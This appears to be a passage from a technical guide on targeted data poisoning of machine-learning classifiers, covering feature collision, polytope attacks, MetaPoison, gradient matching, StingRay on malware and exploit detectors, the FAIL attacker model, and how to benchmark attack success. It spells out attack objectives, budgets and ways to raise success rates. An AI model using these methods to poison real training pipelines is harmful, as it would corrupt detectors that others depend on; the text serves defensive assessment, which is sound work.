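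To change a network's prediction for one picture of a frog, Zhu and colleagues placed five poisoned pictures of ships among the 500 images on which engineers trained a new final layer. The attacker had no access to the engineers' network, but trained surrogate networks on the same 48,000 images that network had learned from. The success rate was close to 50% or higher on most of the eight networks attacked, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. When the engineers retrained every layer, the attack almost always failed. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target in several layers at once, and the attack succeeded in more than 60% of attempts on networks of the same design as the surrogates.

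The following year, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, pointed out a weakness in this objective. Once the target is just inside the hull, the objective cannot fall any further, so the target tends to stay near the edge. In the engineers' own network, where the features are slightly different, it can easily fall outside. They fixed all the weights at $1/k$ and minimised

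$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\| f_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(p_j) \bigr\|^2}{\| f_i(t) \|^2}$$

under the same limit on pixel changes. This puts the target at the average position of the poison images, near the centre of the hull. Zhu and colleagues had written that fixing the weights at $1/k$ would turn their objective into feature collision, but that is a mistake. Feature collision requires each poison image to lie near the target, whereas here only their average has to.

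To check that the central position was responsible for the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. More equal weights generally worked better, especially against network designs that were not among the surrogates. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the computation, so making five poison images in the transfer-learning experiments took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. The success rate was modestly higher than Convex Polytope's when the engineers trained only the final layer. When they retrained the whole network, the best version's success rate was higher by an average of 26.75%, apparently in percentage points.

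The guarantee behind both attacks holds only if the target lies in the hull in the engineers' network as well as in the surrogates, and if the trained classifier puts all the poison images in the desired class. Either condition can fail in practice. In one test with five poison images, Aghakhani and colleagues found that the classifier put 84% of the poison images in the desired class and the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time.

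### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Feature collision and the polytope attacks rely on an educated guess about what will happen in training. The attacker's problem has an exact statement that needs no such guess. Let $P$ be the set of poison images, $S_c$ the clean training data, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $L$ the loss. The attacker wants

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \; L\bigl(t, y_d;\, \theta^*(P)\bigr)
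\quad \text{where} \quad
\theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(S_c \cup P;\, \theta).$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training, in which the engineers find the parameters that best fit the clean and poison images with their correct labels. The left-hand side is the attacker's problem of choosing poison images so that those parameters also give the target the desired class $y_d$. Solving this directly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through an entire training run, which is impractical for a large network.

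*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) approximates the training run by looking only two steps ahead. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate, simulates two training steps on data that include the poison, measures the loss on the target, and adjusts the poison's pixels to reduce it. The poison has to work at any point in training, because the attacker doesn't know when the engineers' network will train on it. A poison made with one surrogate would suit only that network at that stage, so the attack averages over 24 surrogates at different stages. After each adjustment, it trains all of them a little further, and any surrogate that reaches the last stage starts again from random parameters.

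For this method, the attacker needs the training data and the ability to train surrogate models on it, but does not need to know the engineers' initial parameters or the order in which they process the images. The poison images could differ from their originals by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, apart from a slight shift in colour.

MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes, when networks were trained from random parameters on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Feature collision scored 0% in the same setting at every budget that Huang and colleagues tried. They also compared the two methods by retraining an existing network on the full data set, as Shafahi and colleagues had done for feature collision. In that setting, MetaPoison reached 100% with about 25 poison images among 50,000.

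In one successful attack, the target crossed into the attacker's desired class during training even though the poison images were not near it in the network's last feature layer, or even among other images of the target's true class. Copying the target's features therefore cannot fully explain the attack, and Huang and colleagues think the mechanism may not be easy for people to interpret.

Two further experiments show that simple resemblance does not fully explain the effect. In one, poison images from the target's true class caused the model to misclassify the target. With 10% of the data poisoned, this worked on 100% of birds and 95% of aeroplanes, although the attacker could not choose the incorrect class. In the other, Huang and colleagues spread the same amount of poison evenly over all ten classes and still got the class they wanted in 40–50% of cases. An assessor who checks only the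 samples of the desired class could miss both attacks.

### Matching the target's gradient

MetaPoison's look-ahead requires a lot of computation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that one MetaPoison attack takes roughly 8,900 passes through the training set. Their own method needs one trained surrogate and about as much computation as a single pass.

It starts from the attack that the label oracle prevents. If the attacker could add the target to the training set under the desired class, training would adjust the parameters to fit it. The direction of that adjustment comes from the gradient of the loss, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each parameter. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled images until they call for the same adjustment:

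$$\nabla_\theta L(t, y_d;\, \theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta L(p_j, y_d;\, \theta).$$

The size of gradients varies greatly during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. Write $g_t$ for the left-hand side and $g_P$ for the sum of the poison images' gradients. With the surrogate's parameters fixed, the attack minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_P \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|},$$

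which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In contrast to feature collision, the gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so the attack still has a basis when the engineers train the whole network.

If training takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient $g$ of the training loss, the target's loss under the attacker's desired class changes by about $-\alpha \langle g_t, g \rangle$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of that loss. As long as the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, each ordinary training step also moves the target closer to the wrong class. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this under conditions on the step size. But the attack controls only the poison's contribution to $g$, and the clean images, which also contribute, outnumber the poison by at least a hundred to one. Matching the gradients therefore makes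 success plausible, but whether the clean images outweigh the poison has to be tested by experiment.

The attacker in this work knows the design of the engineers' network, but not its initial parameters, the order of the images or the random crops and flips that the engineers apply to them. The attacker needs only the images to be altered and a trained surrogate, not the full training set. While making the poison, the attacker also applies random crops and flips so that it still works after the engineers apply theirs.

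Geiping and colleagues got their main result on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They changed 0.1% of the training images by less than 8 brightness levels and successfully attacked ResNet-34, a common network, trained from random parameters. They describe their method as the first poisoning method to cause a targeted error in a modern network trained from scratch on all of ImageNet. That 0.1% is over a thousand images, far more than the five ship images or single dog image used in the earlier attacks on transfer learning.

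### Resemblance against number of samples

In StingRay, the attacker can trade the strength of each sample against the number of samples. Suppose $k$ samples each copy $s$ of a target's $n$ features. On average, each feature then appears in

$$\frac{k s}{n}$$

of them. To keep this at 15.4 for the target with 50 features, the attacker needs 77 samples at ten features each, 154 at five, about 39 at twenty, and only about 15 if each copies all fifty. This is a rough guide, since it ignores how the classifier responds to combinations of features, but for a linear classifier like Drebin it should be roughly right.

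The label oracle limits how many of the target's features the attacker can copy. With ten copied features, the antivirus engines labelled 11% of the altered apps malicious. At that rate, the attacker would have to publish about 87 apps to get 77 benign-labelled samples, and the other ten would put each of the target's features into about two malicious samples. Suciu and colleagues did not measure the rate for other numbers of features. If the engines labelled half of the samples malicious, the effects of the benign and malicious samples would roughly cancel out. An app with all fifty features might well contain the target's harmful code, and a competent oracle would have good reason to label it malicious.

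The overlay in *Poison Frogs!* shows the same conflict for images. Lowering its opacity from 30% to 20% reduced the success rate, and adding more poison images raised it. The overlay was often hard to recognise at 30% opacity but noticeable at 50%. Geiping and colleagues class StingRay and *Poison Frogs!* as "watermarking" attacks rather than clean-label ones, and consider such attacks easy to detect. Under the definition used here, a frog with a faint aeroplane over it still has a clean label if an annotator would call it a frog. The term "watermarking" also does not fit StingRay, which changes selected pixels and uses no overlay.

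Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of poison images and the pixel limit $\varepsilon$ separately for Bullseye Polytope.

| Poison images | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 28.00% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 42.50% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 49.50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 57.75% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.50% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 33.00% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 40.43% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 39.75% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 43.25% |

Going from three poison images to ten doubled the success rate. Allowing larger changes to the images helped a great deal up to about 0.05 and hardly at all after that. Beyond that point, an attacker would gain more from adding a few images than from risking a visible change. A check that catches only large alterations would leave this attack almost as effective as before.

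The trade-off between how strongly each image is altered and how many images are needed also depends on the method. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, MetaPoison achieved a higher success rate than feature collision with about half as many images. Unlike feature collision, it also still worked without the overlay. An amount of poisoning that seemed too small to succeed with the attacks of 2018 could therefore be enough for those of 2020.

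The attacker can match the target's Twitter features as closely as possible on the exploit predictor, because resembling the target does not put a sample at risk of a wrong label. Suciu and colleagues did this and altered only seven vulnerabilities per attack on average, but just 6% of the attacks succeeded. The attacker could not change the features from vulnerability databases, which still separated the altered samples from the target.

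## What the attacker must know and be able to change

An attacker may be unable to change some of the data a detector uses, such as a vulnerability database that outsiders cannot edit. The attacker may also not know which features the detector uses, how the engineers train it, or which samples are in the training set. Suciu and colleagues describe these limits with a model called FAIL, for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. They wanted finer distinctions than the usual split between "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the classifier, and "black-box" attackers, who know little. Earlier black-box studies had differed in what they gave the attacker, with one providing every feature and another only the raw files.

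### The FAIL questionnaire

| Part | What it describes | Questions for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The features the attacker can read | Which features could the engineers keep secret? Could an outsider get their exact values? |
| Algorithm | The learning algorithm the attacker uses for the surrogate model | Does an outsider know the type of classifier, its training settings or its trained parameters? |
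| Instances | The labelled samples the attacker has | Does the attacker have all, some or none of the training set? Are the attacker's samples enough to train an accurate surrogate? |
| Leverage | The features the attacker can alter | Which features can the attacker change in a poison sample, and what else changes as a result? |

The first three parts determine how closely the surrogate resembles the engineers' classifier, and the fourth limits what the poison can do. An assessor should answer the questions on features and on leverage separately. Anyone can read a vulnerability's severity score, but only the database's editors can change it. An attacker can also change a feature without knowing that it exists. For example, posting tweets to change the words associated with a vulnerability also changes the number of tweets about it.

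### Perceived, actual and potential success

An attacker who works with a surrogate has to guess whether the poison will work. StingRay's attacker releases the poison only if the surrogate misclassifies the target. Suciu and colleagues therefore report three rates. For attack $j$ out of $N$, let $s_j = 1$ if the poisoned surrogate gives the target the desired class, and $v_j = 1$ if the engineers' classifier does so after training on the same poison. Then

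$$\text{perceived} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{actual} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j v_j, \qquad \text{potential} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j v_j .$$

The perceived rate is the attacker's estimate. The actual rate counts only attacks that the attacker would release and that succeed. The potential rate also counts attacks that would have worked but that the attacker would have abandoned. The potential rate is the better measure when the attacker loses little by failing.

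### The image classifier

Suciu and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images, first with full knowledge and then with ten restrictions, each on one part of FAIL. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| What the attacker has | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and leverage | 78 | 70 | 74 |
| Sees the central 39% of each image | 87 | 63 | 67 |
| Sees the central 66% | 84 | 71 | 74 |
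| Surrogate with one hidden layer fewer | 83 | 65 | 68 |
| Surrogate with half the neurons in some layers | 75 | 67 | 72 |
| 35,000 of the 50,000 training images | 73 | 68 | 76 |
| 45,000 images, some not in the training set | 82 | 69 | 74 |
| 50,000 images, some not in the training set | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Limited leverage, "25%" | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| Limited leverage, "50%" | 80 | 71 | 76 |
| Limited leverage, "75%" | 83 | 78 | 79 |

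The 39% and 66% are almost certainly the shares of features the attacker could see, although the original table lists them as unknown features. The table's label would mean that hiding more of the image helped the attacker. To hide features, Suciu and colleagues cropped a frame of three or six pixels from each 32-by-32 image, which leaves 26 × 26 pixels (66%) or 20 × 20 (39%). The leverage rows are also unclear, because their heading is "read-only features", but in a parallel experiment on evasion the percentages are the shares of the image that the attacker could alter.

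None of the restrictions clearly protected the classifier. With 100 targets and a true success rate of 70%, chance gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The ten restricted results have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, about what we would expect if the restrictions made no difference. However, the same 100 targets were probably used in every run, which should make the spread from chance somewhat smaller, so the restrictions may have had small effects.

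The run with full knowledge also shows that chance affects which attacks work. The attacker's surrogate should have matched the engineers' classifier exactly, but eight attacks worked only on the surrogate and four only on the engineers' classifier. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the software, which processed the images in a varying order. Their explanation is convincing because the three rates are identical in the equivalent run on Drebin, whose linear SVM is far less sensitive to the order of its training data.

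Two results seem odd. Limiting the attacker's leverage raised the actual success rate to as much as 78%, and an attacker with 50,000 images did worse than one with 45,000. Suciu and colleagues attribute the first result to smaller alterations making the poisoned images less conspicuous as a group, meaning that they did less damage to overall performance. But overall performance was almost the same with and without the restriction. Retraining alone can change the outcome for 12 targets in 100, so a gain of eight points is weak evidence of any effect.

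Their explanation of the second result doesn't fit the data, and the seven-point difference is small enough to be chance. They say that an attacker with more images of their own is more likely to choose base images that are missing from the engineers' training set, which would weaken the poison. If so, a smaller share of the attacks that worked on the surrogate should also have worked on the engineers' classifier, but the share rose from 84% (69 of 82) to 89% (62 of 70). The success rate fell on the attacker's own surrogate, which had trained on all the base images.

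Every attacker in these tests had at least some of the engineers' images. Even the attackers with images of their own also had 80% of the engineers' training set. The table therefore doesn't show that keeping an image collection private is useless.

### The malware detector

The restrictions mattered much more on Drebin. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks in each setting, so chance accounts for only a percentage point or two of the difference between settings.

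| What the attacker has | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and leverage | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% of the features | 79 | 3 | 5 |
| 60% of the features | 77 | 12 | 13 |
| A different training method for the linear model | 42 | 33 | 42 |
| An SVM with different settings | 38 | 35 | 48 |
| 8,514 of the 85,148 training apps | 69 | 27 | 27 |
| 8,514 apps, none in the training set | 53 | 21 | 24 |
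| 43,865 apps, none in the training set | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Manifest features only, all training apps | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Manifest features only, 8,514 training apps | 49 | 16 | 17 |
| Manifest features only, 851 training apps | 73 | 12 | 13 |

Hiding features from the attacker protected Drebin the most. The invented target from the previous section has 50 features and a total of 2 above the threshold. An attacker who knows 20% of the features sees about ten of those 50. Poison that copies only those ten has to lower each of their weights by more than 0.2, compared with 0.04 if it copies all 50. The attacker's surrogate also lacks the other 40 weights, so it may misclassify the target with much less poison than Drebin would need.

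StingRay's attacker uses the surrogate to decide when to stop adding samples, so an attacker with a poor surrogate may stop too early. This may explain why the attacker who knew 60% of the features did worse (12%) than the one who knew everything but could alter only about 40% of the features (32%). The second attacker could see when the attack had worked and continue until then. A cautious attacker might ignore the surrogate and always use the full budget of 425 apps. Suciu and colleagues did not test this, but one result hints that it would not help much. When the attacker knew 20% of the features, 21% of the attempts failed on the surrogate, mostly after using a large budget, and only about one in ten of those would have worked on Drebin. However, those were probably the hardest targets.

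Keeping the algorithm secret did little to weaken the poison. When the attacker had the wrong SVM settings, the actual success rate fell from 50% to 35%, but the attacker had abandoned many attacks that would have succeeded. The potential rate, which includes those attacks, was 48%, so an attacker who released everything would have done almost as well as before.

Keeping the training apps secret helped the defender more. Attackers with 8,514 apps succeeded 27% of the time if the apps came from Drebin's training set and 21% if they did not. When attackers had 43,865 apps of their own, the actual success rate rose to 29% and the potential rate to 39%, which is another reason to doubt that extra data hurt the image attacker.

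The 32% figure for an attacker who can change only the manifest corresponds to the VirusTotal experiment. It assumes every poison app gets a benign label, so the rate would probably be lower with the engines' real labels.

### Why poison made for one model works on another

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied the relationship between a surrogate and the classifier under attack. Their poisoning experiments concern indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker changes a poison sample $x$ to increase a classifier's loss on clean validation data. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to $x$ on the surrogate, and $g$ the same gradient on the real classifier. Their measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two:

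$$R = \frac{\langle \hat g,\, g\rangle}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}.$$

If $R$ is close to 1, a change that makes the poison more harmful to the surrogate also makes it more harmful to the real classifier. The size of $g$ also matters because it determines how much harm a small change can do. A surrogate is a less reliable guide if its loss varies a lot from one training set to another.

Both factors depend partly on regularization, a penalty during training that keeps a classifier's weights small. Strongly regularized classifiers generally had smaller gradients and resisted poisoning better. The best surrogates usually had about the same level of regularization as the target classifier. Demontis and colleagues note that attackers may be able to estimate that level with existing techniques, so a defender may not be able to keep it secret.

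They also found cases in which an attack through a surrogate did more damage than an attack with full knowledge. They trained classifiers on 500 handwritten eights and nines and let poison make up 20% of the training set. A strongly regularized linear SVM misclassified 4% of test digits without poison, 9% when the attacker knew everything about it, and 26% when the attacker made the poison with a logistic-regression surrogate. An attacker can find more damaging poison by optimizing against a smoother surrogate than by optimizing against the real classifier. Suciu and colleagues use the full-knowledge attacker to set an upper bound on what an attack can achieve, but these results show that testing one full-knowledge attack doesn't guarantee such a bound.

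For poisoning, alignment explains only part of the difference between surrogates. Its correlation with the damage relative to a full-knowledge attack was 0.31 on both digits and faces, compared with 0.91 for evasion attacks on digits. The study assumes that the attacker knows all the features, so it doesn't show whether hiding them works. Targeted attacks may also transfer differently.

### Features outside the attacker's reach

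Like Drebin, the exploit predictor is a linear SVM, but the attacker could alter only its Twitter features, and just 6% of 1,932 simulated attacks succeeded. According to *Technical Report* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the paper, the attacker controls a network of established Twitter accounts but cannot stop other people from tweeting about the target.

Limited leverage is a plausible cause of the low rate, but the attack budget may also have contributed. The attacker could alter at most 20 vulnerabilities, and Suciu and colleagues report that attacks ran out of budget when the data set held few vulnerabilities similar to the target. Still, 20 is about 0.8% of the training set, a larger share than the 0.5% allowed on Drebin, so the budget was not unusually small in relative terms. Without a run in which the attacker could also alter the database features, it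 is impossible to tell how much of the protection came from them.

The breach predictor offers a better comparison because the same classifier faced both kinds of attacker. One simulated attacker had compromised a blacklist, and the other had broken into a few organisations. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence only some of the features that record blacklisting over time, and 63% of the time when the attacker could influence more of them. Suciu and colleagues do not say which rate belongs to which attacker, but the one who had broken into organisations could affect every blacklist, and so could presumably influence more of the features. If so, the attacker who succeeded more often could also change the labels of their own poison.

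The 63% also required letting the attacker alter up to 50 organisations, a generous limit of about 4% of those in the training set. The comparison supports limited leverage as a defence, but it doesn't show that a pipeline with a much larger training set would be equally exposed.

Features that the attacker can't alter don't fully protect a target either. The attacker can choose base instances that already share those features with the target, such as vulnerabilities in the same product. Suciu and colleagues point out that, for the breach predictor, training on such poison gradually reduces the weight of the features the attacker can't change. A feature from an independent source protects a target best when few samples of the attacker's desired class share the target's value for that feature.

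### Whether secrecy lasts

Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising defence for a linear classifier. But secrets can leak when employees change jobs or companies describe their products at conferences, and an attacker who can query a classifier may learn how it works. If Drebin's hidden features became known, the attack's success rate could rise from 3% to 50% without any change to the detector.

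An attacker might also copy a feature without knowing about it. For example, a malware author who moves a whole component from the target into a harmless app would copy any hidden features it produces. In the experiments, attackers copied only the features they knew about. Suciu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to change secret features indirectly, but their 3% and 12% figures do not account for this. The label oracle would limit this approach, as it limits all copying from the target.

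Features the attacker cannot change still limit the attack after the attacker learns that the classifier uses them. For example, an attacker who learns that a vulnerability's severity score matters still cannot edit the database that contains it. Such features are therefore a better basis for a defense than secrecy, even though secrecy had the larger effect on Drebin. A feature can be both secret and outside the attacker's control, such as the number of a security company's customers who have installed an app.

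Secrecy that protects a classifier against evasion may not protect it against poisoning. Suciu and colleagues also ran an evasion attack on handwritten digits, with the same frames cropped from the attacker's images. Its success rate on the real classifier fell from 80% to 7% with the narrow frame and 3% with the wide one, whereas StingRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell by at most a few points. The comparison is rough because the data sets and networks were different, but engineers who have tested their secrecy only against evasion should also test it against poisoning.

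### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a linear classifier to detect phishing pages and retrains it every week on pages that its users submit and its analysts label. An attacker wants the classifier to accept one particular phishing page. The features are the page's words and layout, the age of its domain, and the number of the company's customers who have visited the domain. The company has never disclosed that last feature.

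| Part | Answer for this pipeline | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The attacker can read everything except the visit count. | The surrogate lacks only one feature, but possibly one with a large weight. |
| Algorithm | An engineer named the type of classifier in a public talk. The settings are private. | The assessor should treat the algorithm as known. |
| Instances | The attacker has none of the submitted pages, but can collect many public ones. | The surrogate will be less accurate, but probably still useful. |
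| Leverage | The attacker can write harmless pages with the target's words and layout. Changing a domain's age means buying an old domain, and inflating visit counts means controlling customers' computers. | The domain's age offers some protection and the visit count more. |

Suppose the target's score is 3 above the threshold for phishing. Its words and layout contribute 1, its new domain 0.5 and its low visit count 1.5. If the other weights stayed the same, the poison would have to lower the contribution of the words and layout from 1 to below −2. The classifier would have to treat those features as strong evidence that a page is legitimate, because making them neutral would lower the score by only 1.

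The other weights may change. The attacker can put harmless pages on new, rarely visited domains, and the analysts will correctly label those pages legitimate. The poison then shares all of the target's features, including the secret one, even if the attacker doesn't know about it. The leverage row alone would not show this weakness, because the target already has a low visit count and the attacker does not need to change it. The assessor should therefore check how many legitimate pages in the training set are on new, rarely visited domains. If there are few, a small number of poison pages could noticeably reduce the weight of both features.

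The engineers can check these answers by attacking a private copy of the pipeline three times, once with full knowledge and leverage, once without knowledge of the visit count, and once with full knowledge but only the leverage a real outsider would have. They should record the potential rate each time, because this attacker can submit more pages with almost no effort. If the attack fails only when the attacker doesn't know about the visit count, the pipeline's protection depends on keeping the visit count secret.

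## Testing how often the attack succeeds

When engineers attack a private copy of their own pipeline, the success rate depends heavily on how they set up the test. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created the published experiments for several attacks on image classifiers, then changed one condition at a time. Under conditions close to the original, the feature collision attack succeeded in 92% of attempts. When they switched to ResNet-18, a more widely used network, it succeeded in 4%.

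### Choosing the settings

The engineers should state the poison budget both as a number of samples and as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. The engineers should also state the budget as a share of the desired class, because 500 poison images are 1% of CIFAR-10's training set but 10% of one of its ten classes.

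To see how many images an outsider might supply, researchers searched Google Images for each class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 14 of the dog images but only 5 of the frog images. An attacker can exceed these counts by publishing through several websites. In a data set with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who poisons 10% of one class controls only 0.01% of the images.

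The permitted change per sample can matter more than the budget. The original version of feature collision had no fixed limit, and in one example it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. With a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, its success rate fell from 92% to 7%, while Convex Polytope's fell only from 88% to 80%. In a malware test, the equivalent setting is the number of features the attacker copies.

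Engineers should test the attack on their real training procedure, including whether they retrain the whole network or only its final layer. They should also let the attacker adapt to that procedure. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, gradient matching succeeded in 91.25% of runs when the attacker accounted for the random crops and flips used in training, but in only 32.5% when the attacker did not. Testing only the weaker version would have made these routine crops and flips look like a strong defence.

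The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In a test on Google's Cloud AutoML service, Geiping and colleagues got the attacker's intended class into the five most likely answers in all five runs, but it ranked first in only one. If the system acts on the top answer, only that run counts as a success.

### How many targets and how many seeds

A random seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. Repeating an attack with several seeds shows whether it works reliably on one target, but says little about other targets. Suppose the engineers test $K$ targets with $S$ seeds each and find a success rate $p$. The standard error of $p$ is roughly

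$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{KS}\,\bigl[1+(S-1)\rho\bigr]},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs on the same target. If $\rho$ is 0, every run counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, the extra seeds add nothing.

Geiping and colleagues trained eight new networks for each of ten targets, for a total of 80 runs. If $\rho$ were 0.5, those runs would provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and a success rate of 80% would have a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for 80 independent runs. For a fixed number of retrainings, using more targets and fewer seeds per target gives a better estimate of the average success rate, but several seeds per target are still needed to find out which targets are exposed.

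Schwarzschild and colleagues drew targets at random and criticised earlier work for testing only certain pairs of classes, but their results suggest that those pairs had not inflated the success rates. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on one of its original pairs and 92% on random ones, and the figures for Convex Polytope were 83% and 88%.

In another test, the target image was flipped horizontally after the poison was made, and feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time and Convex Polytope 40%. If the target is a physical object, which will look different in every photograph, the engineers should test the attack on new photographs of it. This problem doesn't arise for an app that reaches the classifier as an unchanged file.

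### Earlier attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark tests every attack with the same limit of 8 brightness levels, the same randomly chosen targets, and usually 100 trials. In one setting, the engineers use transfer learning with a fixed feature extractor and 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poison. In the other, they train a network from random parameters on 50,000 images, 500 of them poison. All figures are success rates in percent.

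| Attack | Original conditions, re-created | Fixed extractor, known to attacker | Fixed extractor, unknown to attacker | Whole network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |

Some of these figures are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope in the second column. With either set of figures, the two older attacks did far worse than in their original settings.

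The success rates against unknown extractors were low partly because the attacker used only one surrogate. In a further test with 250 poison images, feature collision succeeded against unknown extractors 17% of the time when the attacker used one surrogate design and 69% of the time with several.

Gradient matching shows a similar pattern. Geiping and colleagues reported 90% success on ResNet-18 when changes to the images were limited to 16 brightness levels, but 45% under the benchmark's limit of 8. The same poison succeeded only 8% of the time on VGG11, which has a different design. When they made the poison with six surrogate networks of three designs, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35%. A low benchmark score therefore applies only to the version of the attack that was tested, and a better-prepared attacker may succeed much more often.

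### Why some targets are harder than others

*Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu et al., 2025) examines why some targets are easier to poison than others. Its September 2026 revision reports 900 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, with a budget of 1% and eight networks per attack. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. This spread implies that $\rho$, the correlation between runs of the same attack, was at least about 0.3, so eight runs of one attack gave no more information than two or three independent runs.

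They propose three measures of difficulty that an assessor can compute without running an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of checks during clean training in which the network classifies the target correctly:

$$\mathrm{EPA}(t)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[h_{m,n}(t)=y_t\bigr].$$

Here $h_{m,n}$ is the network from training run $m$ after $n$ passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 passes, so each image's EPA came from 4,000 checks. When they trained only a final layer, they averaged the network's confidence in the true class instead. For inputs whose true class is unknown, they suggest using the share of checks that gave the most common prediction.

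EPA doesn't depend on the desired class, but the other two measures do. Poisoning distance starts from a clean network's parameters $\theta_c$ and takes one step in the direction that most quickly makes the desired class more likely:

$$\delta=\min\bigl\{m\ge 0:\ h_{\theta_c-m g}(t)=y_d\bigr\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L(t,y_d;\theta_c).$$

A small $\delta$ means that moving the parameters by a small multiple of the gradient changes the answer. The distance they move is $\delta\|g\|$, so a target with a large gradient can have a small $\delta$ even if the parameters move a long way.

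The third measure is a lower bound on the budget. It comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, who asked how much poison would make training settle at a given set of parameters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poison samples divided by the number of clean ones, $\theta_p$ the chosen parameters, $g_c$ the average gradient of the clean data at those parameters, and $c$ the number of classes. Then

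$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,g_c\rangle}{W\bigl(\frac{c-1}{e}\bigr)},\,0\right\},$$

where $W(z)$ is the number $x$ for which $xe^x=z$. For a neural network, the formula uses the weights of the final layer. Xu and colleagues print the denominator as $W(c-1/e)$, apparently a misprint, which would lower $\tau$ by about a third for ten classes without changing the order of the targets.

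The bound exists because training can converge only where the gradients of the clean and poison samples cancel out. Measured along $\theta_p$, each poison sample can offset at most $W((c-1)/e)$ of the clean gradient, or about 1.10 with ten classes. If the clean samples contribute an average of 0.011 each, the attacker needs at least one poison sample for every 100 clean ones.

The threshold $\tau$ is the minimum budget for reaching one set of parameters, $\theta_p$, but an attacker can use any parameters that give the target the desired class. When Lu and colleagues halved the weights of a logistic-regression model, which leaves its predicted labels unchanged, $\tau$ fell from 1.15 to 0.54. An assessor therefore can't treat a budget below $\tau$ as safe.

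Xu and colleagues tested whether $\delta$ and $\tau$ could tell the easiest desired class from the hardest. Each measure ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten true classes. The researchers attribute the errors for cats and dogs to small differences in success rate, but that doesn't explain why both measures were wrong for horses, where the success rates were 69% and 87%.

### How well EPA predicts success

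The largest test of EPA used 72,000 runs. For each CIFAR-10 class, Xu and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, and attacked each image with every combination of nine desired classes and eight networks. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of runs on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA ones.

Some low-EPA images are not valid targets because the clean network already misclassifies them. The networks classified one car correctly in only 110 of 4,000 checks, an EPA of 0.0275. If the clean network already gives an image the desired class, the attack counts as a success even if the poisoning had no effect. Xu and colleagues don't mention excluding such cases from the plane comparison.

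Runs in which the clean network already assigns the image to the desired class can't explain the gap. A clean network assigns each image only one class, which can match at most one of the nine desired classes. Even if this happened for every low-EPA plane, leaving out those runs would lower the success rate only to about 93.1%. But moving an image from one wrong class to another may be easier than moving it from the right one, so the comparison still needs to be checked on images that the clean network classifies correctly.

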